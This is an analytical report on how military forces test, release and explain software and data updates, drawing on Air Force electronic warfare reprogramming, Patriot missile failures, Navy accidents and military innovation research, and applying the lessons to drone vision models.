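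The 350th wing has developed a Mission Data Risk Matrix to help with the separate decision of how much review to give up. *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming* (Aronson, 2023), an article from the wing, describes the matrix as the core of a faster wartime procedure. Squadrons use it to assess the risk in a data file and explain that risk to commanders. For example, a squadron might tell a commander that the new file identifies the radar that threatens tonight's mission, but that nobody has checked it against four older radars in the area. The commander can then compare that risk with the risk of flying with the old file.

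This is a sensible way to handle a skipped test, because the person responsible for the mission makes the choice after being told what the engineers don't know. But the wing had tried the matrix at several exercises and was still evaluating it in March 2023, and Aronson gives no scale, thresholds or results. It is unclear whether commanders ever refused a file because of the matrix.

### How long an update really takes

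Vedula and colleagues interviewed people involved throughout the process, including staff from the 350th wing, intelligence analysts, aircraft programme managers and testers. They asked how long each step took in the best, average and worst cases.

| Step | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
| Analyse it | An hour or less | 1–4 days | 3 months |
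| Gather intelligence on the radar | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
| Write a data file | Within a week | 6 months | Never, if the intelligence is missing |
| Change the F-16's flight program | 6 months | 12 months | 3 years |
| Test an F-16 update | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Load the update | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or not at all |

These are estimates made from memory in 2021, and the group did not time the steps itself. The best case is an emergency data update for a single radar, which can skip much of the intelligence work, so the rows do not simply add up. Testing data files takes hours, according to the study, so the test times must apply mainly to the flight program. An average change to F-16 code would therefore take about two years, half of it testing.

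The one-week figure for a data file also understates the time needed, because it counts only from when the necessary intelligence is available. The experts said that the whole process took weeks or months, even for a quick data update covering one known threat. The official target for an emergency release is 24 hours. This gap is partly due to measuring from different starting points, but the interviews suggest that the target was more an ambition than normal practice.

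In 2023, when F-15s and B-52s received updates every three months, Koslov set the wing a goal of three hours. The following year Koslov told Breaking Defense that the wing had met the goal in an exercise called Rapid Raven. According to Air Combat Command's *Rapid Raven 24-1*, the exercise began when the wing received an emergency request about a complex new transmitter. It therefore left out noticing the signal among thousands of others and persuading headquarters that it mattered, steps that can take longer than writing the file. The result shows that the work after a request can be very fast when everybody is ready for it.

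Fenner kept the goal. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that Fenner wanted fixes to reach operational forces less than three hours after a problem was discovered, which is a harder test because the timing starts earlier. Fenner also went to a trade show to look for software that could automate parts of the job, but was "not sold yet" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*).

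### Moving queues and stored-up trouble

Automating one step does not necessarily make the whole process faster. If a laboratory can test ten new files a week, and a new program raises the number of changed signals that analysts identify from ten a week to twenty, the laboratory's queue grows by ten files a week. After eight weeks, a new file has to wait another eight weeks to be tested. Vedula and colleagues found many such bottlenecks, including shortages of trained staff and test computers. They estimated that further automation of the existing process might make it about ten times faster at best, which would cut some steps from months to days, but not to minutes.

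Some delays would remain even if programmers worked faster. Fighters fly closer to enemy radars than most intelligence aircraft do, so their receivers could supply some of the best data. But many fighters cannot record this data, and in other cases the recordings are too highly classified to share or the manufacturer's contract restricts access. Before loading new software, maintenance crews may also have to remove equipment that could cause a fire.

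Pressure for speed has also led programmers to use data files for repairs that belong in the code. Suppose a fault in the flight program makes the receiver respond wrongly to one radar. Correcting the code could take two years, so a programmer adds a misleading entry to the data file that makes the receiver respond correctly. This protects the crew in the meantime, but once the code is corrected, the entry may cause a wrong response again because the fault it offset is gone.

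Programmers told Vedula and colleagues that they sometimes resorted to workarounds like this. The group warns that such workarounds make software less flexible and may require extra tests when the flight program changes. They also weaken the case for fast data updates, which depends on data and code having separate functions. An organisation that allows workarounds needs to list them and name the person who will remove each one when the proper repair is ready.

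### An F-35 file in six weeks

Naval Aviation News' *NAWCWD Team Delivers F-35 MDF in Record Time* (2025) describes how Navy and Air Force staff rushed an update after a Marine Corps F-35 squadron aboard the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln was ordered to the Middle East earlier than expected. They finished the data file for the region in six weeks instead of the usual three months. It included more than 100 intelligence updates and design features.

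The commander of the squadron that led the work credited close cooperation between engineers, testers and fleet support staff, and the account contains no mention of omitted tests. Even so, the file arrived two weeks after the Marines did. The case shows that an organisation can halve its usual time by concentrating people on one job, though presumably not for every file at once. It also gives a realistic idea of how quickly a complete F-35 file can be produced, whereas the three-hour exercise covered only a single new radar.

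### Unfamiliar equipment on Ukraine's F-16s

Denmark and the Netherlands gave Ukraine F-16s with an electronic warfare system that American forces did not use. The 350th wing's 68th Electronic Warfare Squadron had to learn how the system worked before reprogramming it, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force unit works to reprogram electronic warfare system on F-16s*. Danish and Norwegian partners supplied data, and the squadron, which normally works from bases in the United States, sent staff to a partner's laboratory abroad. The squadron's chief engineer called the job "uncharted policy" and said that most reprogramming centres would have refused it.

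Separating data from code protects only people who know where the boundary lies. Engineers working on a familiar receiver know which values the code accepts and what it does with them. They have to learn this for an unfamiliar receiver, which is probably why the partner's laboratory mattered as much as its data. A drone maker that builds on somebody else's vision model has a similar problem, usually without the supplier's engineers there to help.

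The Air Force expected Ukraine to report how the equipment performed in combat, which would help the squadron improve later updates. Neither this account nor the one about the F-35 file covers whether users found errors afterwards. Both rely on information from the organisations that did the work, and those organisations chose to publicise how quickly they did it.

### The laboratory behind the F-35's data

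Fast data updates depend on good test facilities. The US Reprogramming Laboratory in Florida creates and tests the F-35's mission data, with a separate set for each region where the aircraft might fight. In its report for the 2020 fiscal year, the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, found that the laboratory could not reproduce combat conditions against a major power. Each of its two test lines had eight high-quality channels for imitating radar signals, up from three, but the F-35 programme's own 2014 analysis had recommended 16 to 20.

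The laboratory's programming tools were cumbersome, and each set worked only with particular versions of the aircraft's software. The programme office had also cut the money for flight tests of new mission data, so the inadequate laboratory was the only place to test it. A data file and a flight program can each pass their own tests and still fail together, but under the six-month release cycle, mission data was usually ready only after the main flight tests had ended. DOT&E reported that the final combination of flight software, data and support systems therefore received little or no testing before release.

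Public information on the laboratory has become scarcer since then. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for 2021 recommended that the programme finish defining what the laboratory needed for the aircraft's next major upgrade. By then the programme had found its six-month software cycle unsustainable and was moving to yearly releases. DOT&E's 2023 report mentions the laboratory only in a list of completed cybersecurity tests, and warns that frequent software releases were straining the teams that do such tests.

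An intruder who altered a data file at the laboratory could affect many aircraft at once. In 2024 testers began new cybersecurity assessments there, including a simulated attack, and DOT&E expected them to continue into 2025. But the F-35's cybersecurity test team lost many of its staff that year, and only three of nine planned test events took place. DOT&E does not mention the laboratory in its latest report, so the last published count is eight channels. The programme may have bought the missing equipment, or DOT&E may have stopped reporting on it.

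Some of these problems are organisational. The programme office that wanted the aircraft in service also controlled the budget for testing its data. DOT&E could not pay for the test flights itself, although it could publish its objections.

### Equipment that reprograms itself

Even a much better version of this process may be too slow for the newest radars. These radars generate their signals in software and can switch during a flight to one that nobody has recorded, so a library of known signals contains no match. Vedula and colleagues conclude that aircraft will have to adapt within seconds to minutes. For the long term, they recommend cognitive electronic warfare, in which onboard learning algorithms identify unfamiliar signals and work out how to counter them. Such a system was the study's ultimate goal from the start, so the study is better evidence of what is wrong with the existing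 process than of the need for this particular remedy.

Koslov told Breaking Defense (2023) that cognitive electronic warfare was more a "buzzword" than a reality, that equipment able to reprogram itself was "pretty far away", and that a person would have to stay involved in the meantime. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the estimate may be out of date, but such equipment would still be difficult to approve. In ordinary reprogramming, engineers examine the change, a laboratory tests it, a command authorises it and a commander decides whether to load it. Equipment that learns a new response in flight uses it before any of these checks can take place.

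An intermediate design, which Vedula and colleagues call adaptive electronic warfare, keeps more of the old protection. The equipment reacts during the flight but follows complex preset instructions. Testers can try each preset response in advance, though not every situation in which the equipment might select it. However, the equipment may have no good response to something really new. A learning system could have fixed limits, such as frequencies on which it must never transmit, and could return to its approved version after landing while engineers examine what it had learned. The Defense Science Board advises testing the limits of such equipment beforehand, which works only if the equipment has limits that it cannot change.

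Retrained drone software has the same weakness in a less obvious form. Developers can replace a vision model's parameter file without changing the code that runs it, so an official used to electronic warfare could easily class the new file as data and send it through the fast procedure. The Air Force lets data through quickly because the code restricts what the data can do. The fields in a mission data file have fixed meanings, but retraining can change a model's response to every vehicle, and the code around the model restricts very little beyond the form of its answer.

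For the same reason, a risk matrix would be harder to complete for a retrained model than for a data file. Engineers can list the radars they have not checked a data file against. They can also list the conditions in which they have not tested a retrained model, such as snow or dusk, but they cannot list all the ways its behaviour may have changed.

Much of the Air Force's procedure would still work for drones. Whatever kind of software it uses, a force could adopt the three priorities, the interim advice to crews, the message explaining the effects of loading or not loading, and the report of what each unit has installed. It could also create a boundary between quick and slow updates by giving the vehicle module a separate table of the types it may mark as targets. If the enemy started using a captured lorry that the module already recognised, an officer could add that type to the table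 within hours, after a short check for confusion with civilian lorries. A model retrained to recognise a new type would have to go through the full set of trials.

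## What happens when operators and procedures lag behind the software?

A correct update can still fail the people who depend on it if it reaches them late or nobody tells them what has changed. The best-documented cases involve Patriot, an American air defence system that combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to fire at an Iraqi missile while the software to correct its fault was still on the way. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew, although the Patriot crews had mostly done what the Army had trained them to do.

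### The timing error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base never engaged it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the congressional auditors now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

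When a Patriot radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile should appear next and processes only the radar returns from that area, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the computer had to convert into seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer kept only 24 binary digits. It therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds on every tenth of a second. An hour contains 36,000 tenths, so the error grew by

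0.000000095 × 36,000 ≈ 0.0034 seconds per hour.

The range gate shifted by this accumulated error multiplied by the missile's speed.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

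Officials told GAO that Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent, which happened after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, so its gate had shifted by about five times that limit. The distances in the table imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. GAO elsewhere gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second, which would make the final shift about 575 metres, still enough for the battery to lose the missile.

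The rounding error was a software fault, but it probably did little harm when Patriot was used as its engineers had intended. They expected it to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles, and to move every few hours to avoid detection. Restarting the computer reset the clock to zero. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in one place, ran for days and faced targets more than twice as fast as those the engineers had planned for.

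### Five days to correct, ten days to deliver

The Army modified the software six times during the conflict, but it was much less effective at finding out how the system performed. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders decided against portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February the Patriot project office in Alabama received Israeli data showing the 20 per cent shift after eight hours.

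Engineers had a correction ready by 16 February. Because the error grew in proportion to running time, they could also have worked out from the Israeli figure that the system would fail after about 20 hours. Nobody did, because officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for so long. On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and told them that new software was coming, but it did not specify how long was too long. The battery at Dhahran must have begun its last continuous run at about that time. The new software arrived on 26 February, the day after the attack, because arranging wartime transport had delayed it.

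A restart took 60 to 90 seconds. Restarting every eight hours would have put each battery out of service for less than five minutes a day, and crews could have restarted the six batteries around Dhahran in turn. The message of 21 February needed only an instruction to restart and the number of hours between restarts. With a correct clock, the battery would at least have had a chance to fire, though it might still not have saved the barracks, since analysts have long disputed how many Scuds Patriot stopped.

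### Eight causes of one shootdown

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

American investigators blamed the misidentification on a failure of the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which should answer a coded radio query. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that they found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed its procedures. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), identified eight contributory factors. The middle column of this table sorts them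 by type.

| Factor | Type | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | Software setting | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not only those Iraq might have |
| The Tornado's IFF | Equipment fault | It had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning |
| Rules of engagement | Organisation | They did not prevent a crew from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft |
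| Firing doctrine and training | Organisation | Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms |
| Battery operating alone | Organisation | Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States |
| Battery's IFF procedures | Organisation | It had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode |
| Aircraft routing | Organisation | Planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries |
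| Instructions to aircrew | Organisation | Guidance on flying without IFF was misleading |

The only known malfunction was on the Tornado. Patriot's software applied its criteria as written, and someone could have narrowed them to the Iraqi threat before the war, much as air forces prepare a separate mission data file for each region. The crew could also have waited, which required no new software. The British board concluded that the computer would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

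### An order that came to mean "fire"

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the accidents, describes what followed in *Patriot Wars*.

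Radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The missile switched on its seeker as it approached the supposed target, found no ballistic missile there and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

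The false track was a technical fault, but the standby rule was an update, since it changed the instructions for a fielded system. The rule was supposed to make Patriot safer, but it turned a routine order into a command to fire, and at least one person who gave such orders was not thinking of this at the time. Central Command took more than 20 months to release the official findings on the accident, according to a Washington Post article kept in the AI Incident Database.

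The Defense Science Board (2005), in the public summary of its review of Patriot, judged that a largely automatic system with operators trained to trust it would suit a heavy missile attack. But in the 30 days of the 2003 campaign, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights in view of so many batteries, even very unlikely errors could be expected. The Board also found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had made a determined effort to fix it.

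### Twelve years of training for the last war

Patriot crews had become less prepared for this kind of ambiguity since 1991. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of all aircraft had "atrophied". Hawley adds that the Army reduced its crews' training and experience after the Gulf War, when confidence in the automatic mode was high.

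The Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and said Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Hawley and Mares (2007) report in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* that people in the air defence community called the entry-level crew certificate a learner's permit.

The Army then developed Post-Deployment Build 6, new software meant to correct many of the deficiencies that had contributed to the shootdowns. Between autumn 2005 and summer 2006, Hawley and Mares watched a unit prepare to test it. The unit completed its training events, so an attendance record would have shown everyone as trained, but individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives.

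Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of later Patriot upgrades, particularly when events did not follow the script. By then the Army had taught crews to question the system's classifications, but it had not substantially lengthened their training. Hawley had some stake in this interpretation, having warned against relying on the automatic mode as early as 1992. But the Defense Science Board and the Army's board reached similar conclusions about training, which makes his interpretation more credible.

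### How a more accurate version can make a team worse

Patriot crews trusted the system too generally. Updates can also cause problems for people who have learned precisely when to trust a system, because what they learned may no longer be true. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a game played by online workers.

An AI adviser called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not defective. The player could accept the label or pay for a perfect check. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and checking always netted zero. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time at first, so a player who accepted every label would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). But its errors followed a pattern, such as being wrong about every blue square. A player who worked this out could check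 the blue squares, accept everything else, and earn 80 × 4 = 320 cents per 100 objects.

The game lasted 150 rounds. At round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 per cent, and the researchers divided the players into three groups. For one group, the features that marked Marvin's errors stayed the same. For another, Marvin made errors on only part of the old pattern, such as small blue squares. For the third, Marvin made errors on objects it had previously labelled correctly. These players did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn a new pattern. The update that added no new errors improved the team's results.

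The payments explain why the losses could outweigh the gain. A player who keeps checking blue squares and accepts everything else after the update still earns 320 cents per 100 objects if all 15 of Marvin's remaining errors are blue squares. Learning the narrower pattern would raise that to 340 cents. In the worst case, all 15 errors fall on objects the player accepts, and earnings drop to 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents. Each new error on an accepted object costs the player 20 cents, which is as much as they could gain by learning the narrower pattern.

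These players could not learn to judge the objects unaided, because the researchers assigned the correct labels at random. A drone pilot can often recognise a lorry without help, which should protect the pilot from some of a vehicle module's new errors. But a crew may never find out that a mark was false, whereas the players saw their result after every round. Frequent updates also leave little time for learning. A crew that examined five marks a day would see 70 in the two weeks before the next version, fewer than the 75 that players had before their first update.

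Bansal and colleagues also measured how much ordinary retraining changes a model's errors. They trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, one set on 200 examples and another on 5,000. The second set was more accurate, but it repeated only 40 to 76 per cent of the first set's correct answers. On the same measure, the vehicle module with 40 regressions would score 96 per cent (860 out of 900). The problem is probably smaller for drones than the low scores suggest, because a 25-fold increase in data is a much bigger change than a fortnightly update. A training penalty like that of Yan and colleagues prevented some of the new errors.

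### Recent accidents at sea

Crews also misjudge a system when they do not know what state it is in. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18, whose two crew members ejected safely, and narrowly missed another. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* summarises the Navy's investigation. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed repeatedly during the deployment, but the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. The Navy later found that the IFF's software problem affected ships across the fleet.

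The investigators also found weak training and poor coordination. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the battle watch captain gave no order to stop firing for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting the combat system and started 15 training initiatives. It still held the ship's commander responsible for the decision to fire.

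Two accidents happened during tests of autonomous boats off California in the summer of 2025. On 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of harbour when the vessel's engine started. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy statement that blamed an "inadvertent command". Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), a blog post that reproduces a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, gives more detail. An operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that disabled the safety lock on the autonomy software. The software was set to keep the vessel 80 metres from every other object, but the vessel was tied to the support boat. The vessel sped off, swerved and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. The captain had no way to take control, but other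 crews completed the rescue within three minutes.

In the other accident, a drone boat stalled during a test in July, and a second boat ran into it and jumped over its deck while officials were trying to correct a software fault. Citing one anonymous person with direct knowledge, Reuters reported in August 2025 that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers.

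The two accidents show how hard it is to supervise a machine whose mode is not visible. They are not clear cases of a bad update, because none of these accounts attributes either accident to a new software version. After the June accident, engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of the current mode, and rival companies agreed to share safety lessons. The Navy kept the boats, and Barrett (2026), in *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*, reported their first use in such an exercise in July 2026.

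### What to send with an update

Crews need a short notice of what the new version does differently, especially what it does worse. If testers have already sorted the module's 40 regressions by what the images show, that list contains most of what the notice needs. The notice might say that version eight finds more trucks under nets but often marks closed farm lorries as military at dusk, so crews should make a second pass before attacking any lorry in poor light. This would give crews a definite condition and a definite action, which the message to Dhahran did not.

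The notice should also cover changes to procedures and go to everyone who gives orders about the system. A notice sent only to launcher crews would not have helped the tactical director in 2003. If a change affects when the system can act without a person, the display should also show the change, because people under pressure forget notices.

Crews need thorough training in how to question an automated system, then a short session on each update. Hawley and Mares cite an estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice at a complex job to become an entry-level expert. No force can repeat that for each version, so crews need to develop the general skill before the updates begin, through scenarios with unannounced surprises followed by detailed feedback. The session for each update then needs to cover only what has changed, and should end by testing whether crews catch the new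 errors. Hawley and Mares warn that a scenario loses its value after about three uses because trainees recognise it, but the regressions in each new version would supply fresh material.

Crews also need a quick way to report surprises, and someone has to respond to those reports. The Army learned of the Patriot timing error only because another country's forces had recorded their data. A report should be able to trigger an interim warning before the cause is known, and the warning should reach every crew with the same version. People on the Gettysburg knew that the IFF kept failing, but the watch did not. Drone crews would need some reason to report a false mark.

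### The cost in time

All this takes time, and a force that updates every two weeks does so because it has little time to spare. But one hour of training per update would take each crew only 26 hours a year. Testers can draft the notice during the trials, so it need not delay the release. A message can also reach crews faster than software, as one did in 1991. In an emergency, a force could send the update with a two-line warning and hold the training session afterwards.

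Finding time to tell crews about each update is easier than keeping their attention. Crews who receive weekly notices may stop reading them, and a unit with several versions in its stores may confuse them. Developers can reduce this burden by releasing noticeable changes together, and by preferring a slightly less accurate version that makes few new errors. More warnings can also make crews too suspicious of the software. Hawley points out that operators who distrust the automation may intervene too much during a mass missile attack, when they most need its speed.

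Skipping the notices and training can take more time than it saves. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) argues that when nobody has mapped how a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and then bypass it. The paper offers no measurements of this, but something similar happened to Patriot. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for such approval, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the campaign. Hawley reported that similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

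## Which military organisations adapt well, and do the same traits keep them safe?

Armed forces seem to adapt best when they judge their own results honestly, train everyone to the same standard and let front-line units experiment. Honest judgement and common training also help to prevent accidents. Experimenting is riskier, because a practice that works well inside one unit may be dangerous when that unit operates with another. This evidence comes from two groups of scholars who have mostly worked separately, one studying why armed forces change and the other why hazardous organisations have accidents.

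### Who starts a change

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen argued that armed forces rarely make big changes unless politicians who fear defeat step in, often with the help of dissenting officers. He reasoned that change threatens military routines and careers. Posen's main case is British air defence before the Second World War. The Royal Air Force preferred bombers, but ministers pushed it to invest in the fighters and radar that defended Britain in 1940.

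Stephen Rosen disagreed in *Winning the Next War* (1991). According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Military Innovation* (2005), Rosen saw innovation as a slow process that begins inside the armed forces. Senior officers who believe in a new way of fighting create a career path for it, and the new way takes hold as young officers on that path reach high rank. The US Navy did this for aviation by reserving command of aircraft carriers for aviators.

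Both mechanisms take years, so neither explains how a drone module can change every two weeks. They are more relevant to who controls those changes. Ministers can insist on tests, and testing will attract able officers only if it leads to promotion.

Adam Grissom's 2006 review found that the field's main theories all described change from the top down. Other scholars have studied change that starts with troops in the field. Theo Farrell (2010) studied successive British brigades in Helmand, Afghanistan. Some got better at the army's existing ways of fighting, while others tried new methods that gave more weight to winning over the population. Farrell argued that staff turnover and weak institutional memory can make such experiments easier. That is a problem for anyone who wants a force to remember its past mistakes. Nina Kollars (2014) studied American soldiers who fitted guns and improvised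 armour to cargo trucks. In her account, wartime innovation depends on an exchange between the soldiers who improvise and the officials who buy equipment.

Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that whether a force adopts an innovation depends on the innovation's cost and the force's organisational capital, meaning its capacity to reorganise itself. A force has more of this capital if it funds experiments, defines its purpose broadly and is not too old and settled. Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and reorganisation, so few navies adopted them. Suicide bombing cost very little, but some long-established armed groups never adopted it because it did not suit how they were organised. Retraining a small vision model is also cheap, so if Horowitz is right, differences between forces that do it should depend mainly on organisation.

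### Three armies on the Western Front

In *Dying to Learn* (2021), Hunzeker asks why the German army learned faster than the British and French armies in the First World War and still lost. To learn, an army has to come up with new ideas, pick out the good ones and get everyone to use them. Hunzeker predicts that an army will do this fastest if it gives front-line commanders a moderate amount of authority, keeps tight central control of training, and has trained analysts who can reach the high command and tell it things it does not want to hear.

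Delegation produces new ideas, but too much of it lets subordinates ignore changes they dislike. Central training counters that resistance. In an interview with Filipoff, also called *Dying to Learn*, Hunzeker said that a method degrades like a photocopy of a photocopy when many schools or front-line units teach it. The German army's training was more centralised than its opponents' before the war, and the army centralised it further during the war. The British army did not fully centralise its training until mid-1918, and the French army never really did. Hunzeker gives less credit to individual generals. Erich Ludendorff became famous for the storm troop tactics of 1918, but the army had done much of the work of developing them under his predecessor.

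With only three armies to test a theory with three variables, it is hard to tell which feature mattered most. Historians have also become more generous to the British. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2019), reviewing a book on how the British army learned, writes that modern scholarship has demolished the old view that its officers could not understand trench warfare. And faster learning did not win the war for Germany. One explanation, from Matthew Tattar of the US Naval War College as summarised in The Signal (2025), is that opponents copy and counter new technology so quickly that the benefit of having it first soon disappears. If so, a release authority should be careful about skipping tests to field an update a few days earlier, because the advantage may last only weeks, while a regression can stay in the model for many versions.

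Unlike an independent tester, Hunzeker's analysts also work for the high command, though they are free to disagree with it. Their job is to ask whether a new method beats the enemy, so they could assess a vehicle module very well without ever checking how often it marks civilian lorries. Even these posts may be hard to fill, since Hunzeker says that careers in analysis are often a dead end.

### Mapping software written by its users

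The closest of these cases to military AI is FalconView, a program that displays maps and flight plans on an ordinary PC. In *War Upon the Map*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2010, Lindsay (2006) traces how American pilots developed it in competition with the Air Force's official systems. The official planning computer of the late 1980s was the size of a refrigerator and took four people to lift. In 1993 Major Robert Sandford of the Air National Guard, the part-time reserve, obtained 475,000 dollars and hired a small team at the Georgia Institute of Technology. F-16 crews had a tested version by the following June.

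The program then spread from user to user. The Air Force officially adopted it in 1997, the Navy issued its first release in 1998 and the Army followed in 2002, according to NIFC's *Department Of Defense Usage of FalconView*. By 2006, all its versions had cost a total of about 20 million dollars. The official program meant to replace it was on course to cost more than a billion dollars in its first decade and had not yet fielded a certified version.

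Lindsay explains the difference with a theory from business research, which holds that the people who expect to gain most from an innovation tend to produce it unless they can easily get somebody else to. Pilots know things about flight planning that they find hard to write down as requirements, and a contractor may take years to deliver what they do write down. Once computers were cheap, it cost less for pilots to write the software themselves or sit beside the person who did. They gave the software away because other users improved it.

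At its fastest, this process easily matched the pace of drone software in Ukraine. In 2002, during Operation Anaconda in Afghanistan, an Air Force Reserve officer changed an add-on for importing intelligence data almost daily during the battle. Military networks did not accept unapproved programs, so the officer had disguised the add-on as a Word document. This helped the people running the battle but hid the program from those responsible for knowing what was on the network. A faulty file could have spread the way the video game *Doom* did. Somebody on the FalconView team put the game on the disc with the first version, and it stayed there for three years, until security managers at one squadron objected.

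FalconView's users had a strong reason to find errors. One navigator told Lindsay that navigators could fly with unfinished software because "if they screwed up it was their wings anyway". The crew of an attack drone is usually kilometres from its target. If the vehicle module marks a civilian van, the error endangers other people, so the crew's self-interest is a much weaker safeguard.

Lindsay had used FalconView as a naval officer and relied heavily on interviews with the people involved, though several of them had also worked on the official systems. FalconView survived because the Air National Guard protected it and a permanent team of engineers maintained the code when officers moved on, so his conclusion is not simply that users do better than officials. In 1998 outside reviewers at Carnegie Mellon University found FalconView well designed but too dependent on particular people.

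In a later book, which Grossman introduces in *Book Review*, Lindsay argues that the right arrangement depends on the problem. Formal, centralised systems work best on stable, well-defined problems, such as the air defence of Britain in 1940. Local improvisation works better when the problem is ambiguous or keeps changing. A mismatch in either direction causes trouble, and the enemy can turn one kind of problem into the other, so no arrangement stays right for long. A force could apply this to different parts of the same module, using local experiment for camouflage, which changes from week to week, and a common standard for ambulances and buses, whose appearance changes slowly.

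### When innovation makes a force weaker

Most of this research assumes that innovation is good. Rosen searched for clear cases of bad innovation in the American armed forces and found none. In the conference paper *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, Kuo (2021) tries to explain when innovation does harm. The article version was published in 2022 as *Dangerous Changes*.

A military service is in danger when its commitments grow while its money or personnel shrink, which Kuo calls a wicked mismatch. Either pressure alone tends to produce gradual change, with time for exercises and trials. Under both, officers doubt that their service can do its job, so they listen to radical proposals, interpret weak evidence favourably and rush the vetting. They also give up older capabilities to pay for a new one, which leaves the service with nothing to fall back on if the new one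 performs poorly in war.

Kuo's main case is British tank warfare. Kuo thinks Britain performed poorly in the North African desert in 1941 and 1942 because the army had listened too much to tank enthusiasts, rather than because conservative generals had suppressed them, as is often said. The army had formed armoured brigades made up almost entirely of tanks, and expected them to fight with very little help from infantry and artillery. The German army, most of which still moved on foot or by horse and rail, had added tanks and radios to methods in which all arms worked together.

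Kuo argues that opponents of change, whom he calls maintainers, are useful because their objections force innovators to show that a new idea works. In a wicked mismatch, leaders are more likely to dismiss their objections. Independent testers are in much the same position, and the Pentagon has cut its testing staff while ordering faster deployment of AI.

Kuo treats only the British case as a direct test of this theory, and limits the theory to peacetime innovation because combat gives armies feedback that peace does not. But crews seldom learn about an AI system's false marks even in combat, so the theory may still apply to those errors in wartime. In a dissertation, Kuo (2022) adds that the capabilities lost during innovation may matter as much as those gained. With the vehicle module, crews could lose their own skill at telling vehicles apart, which would leave the force with no good alternative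 when an update fails.

### Can an organisation run a dangerous system safely?

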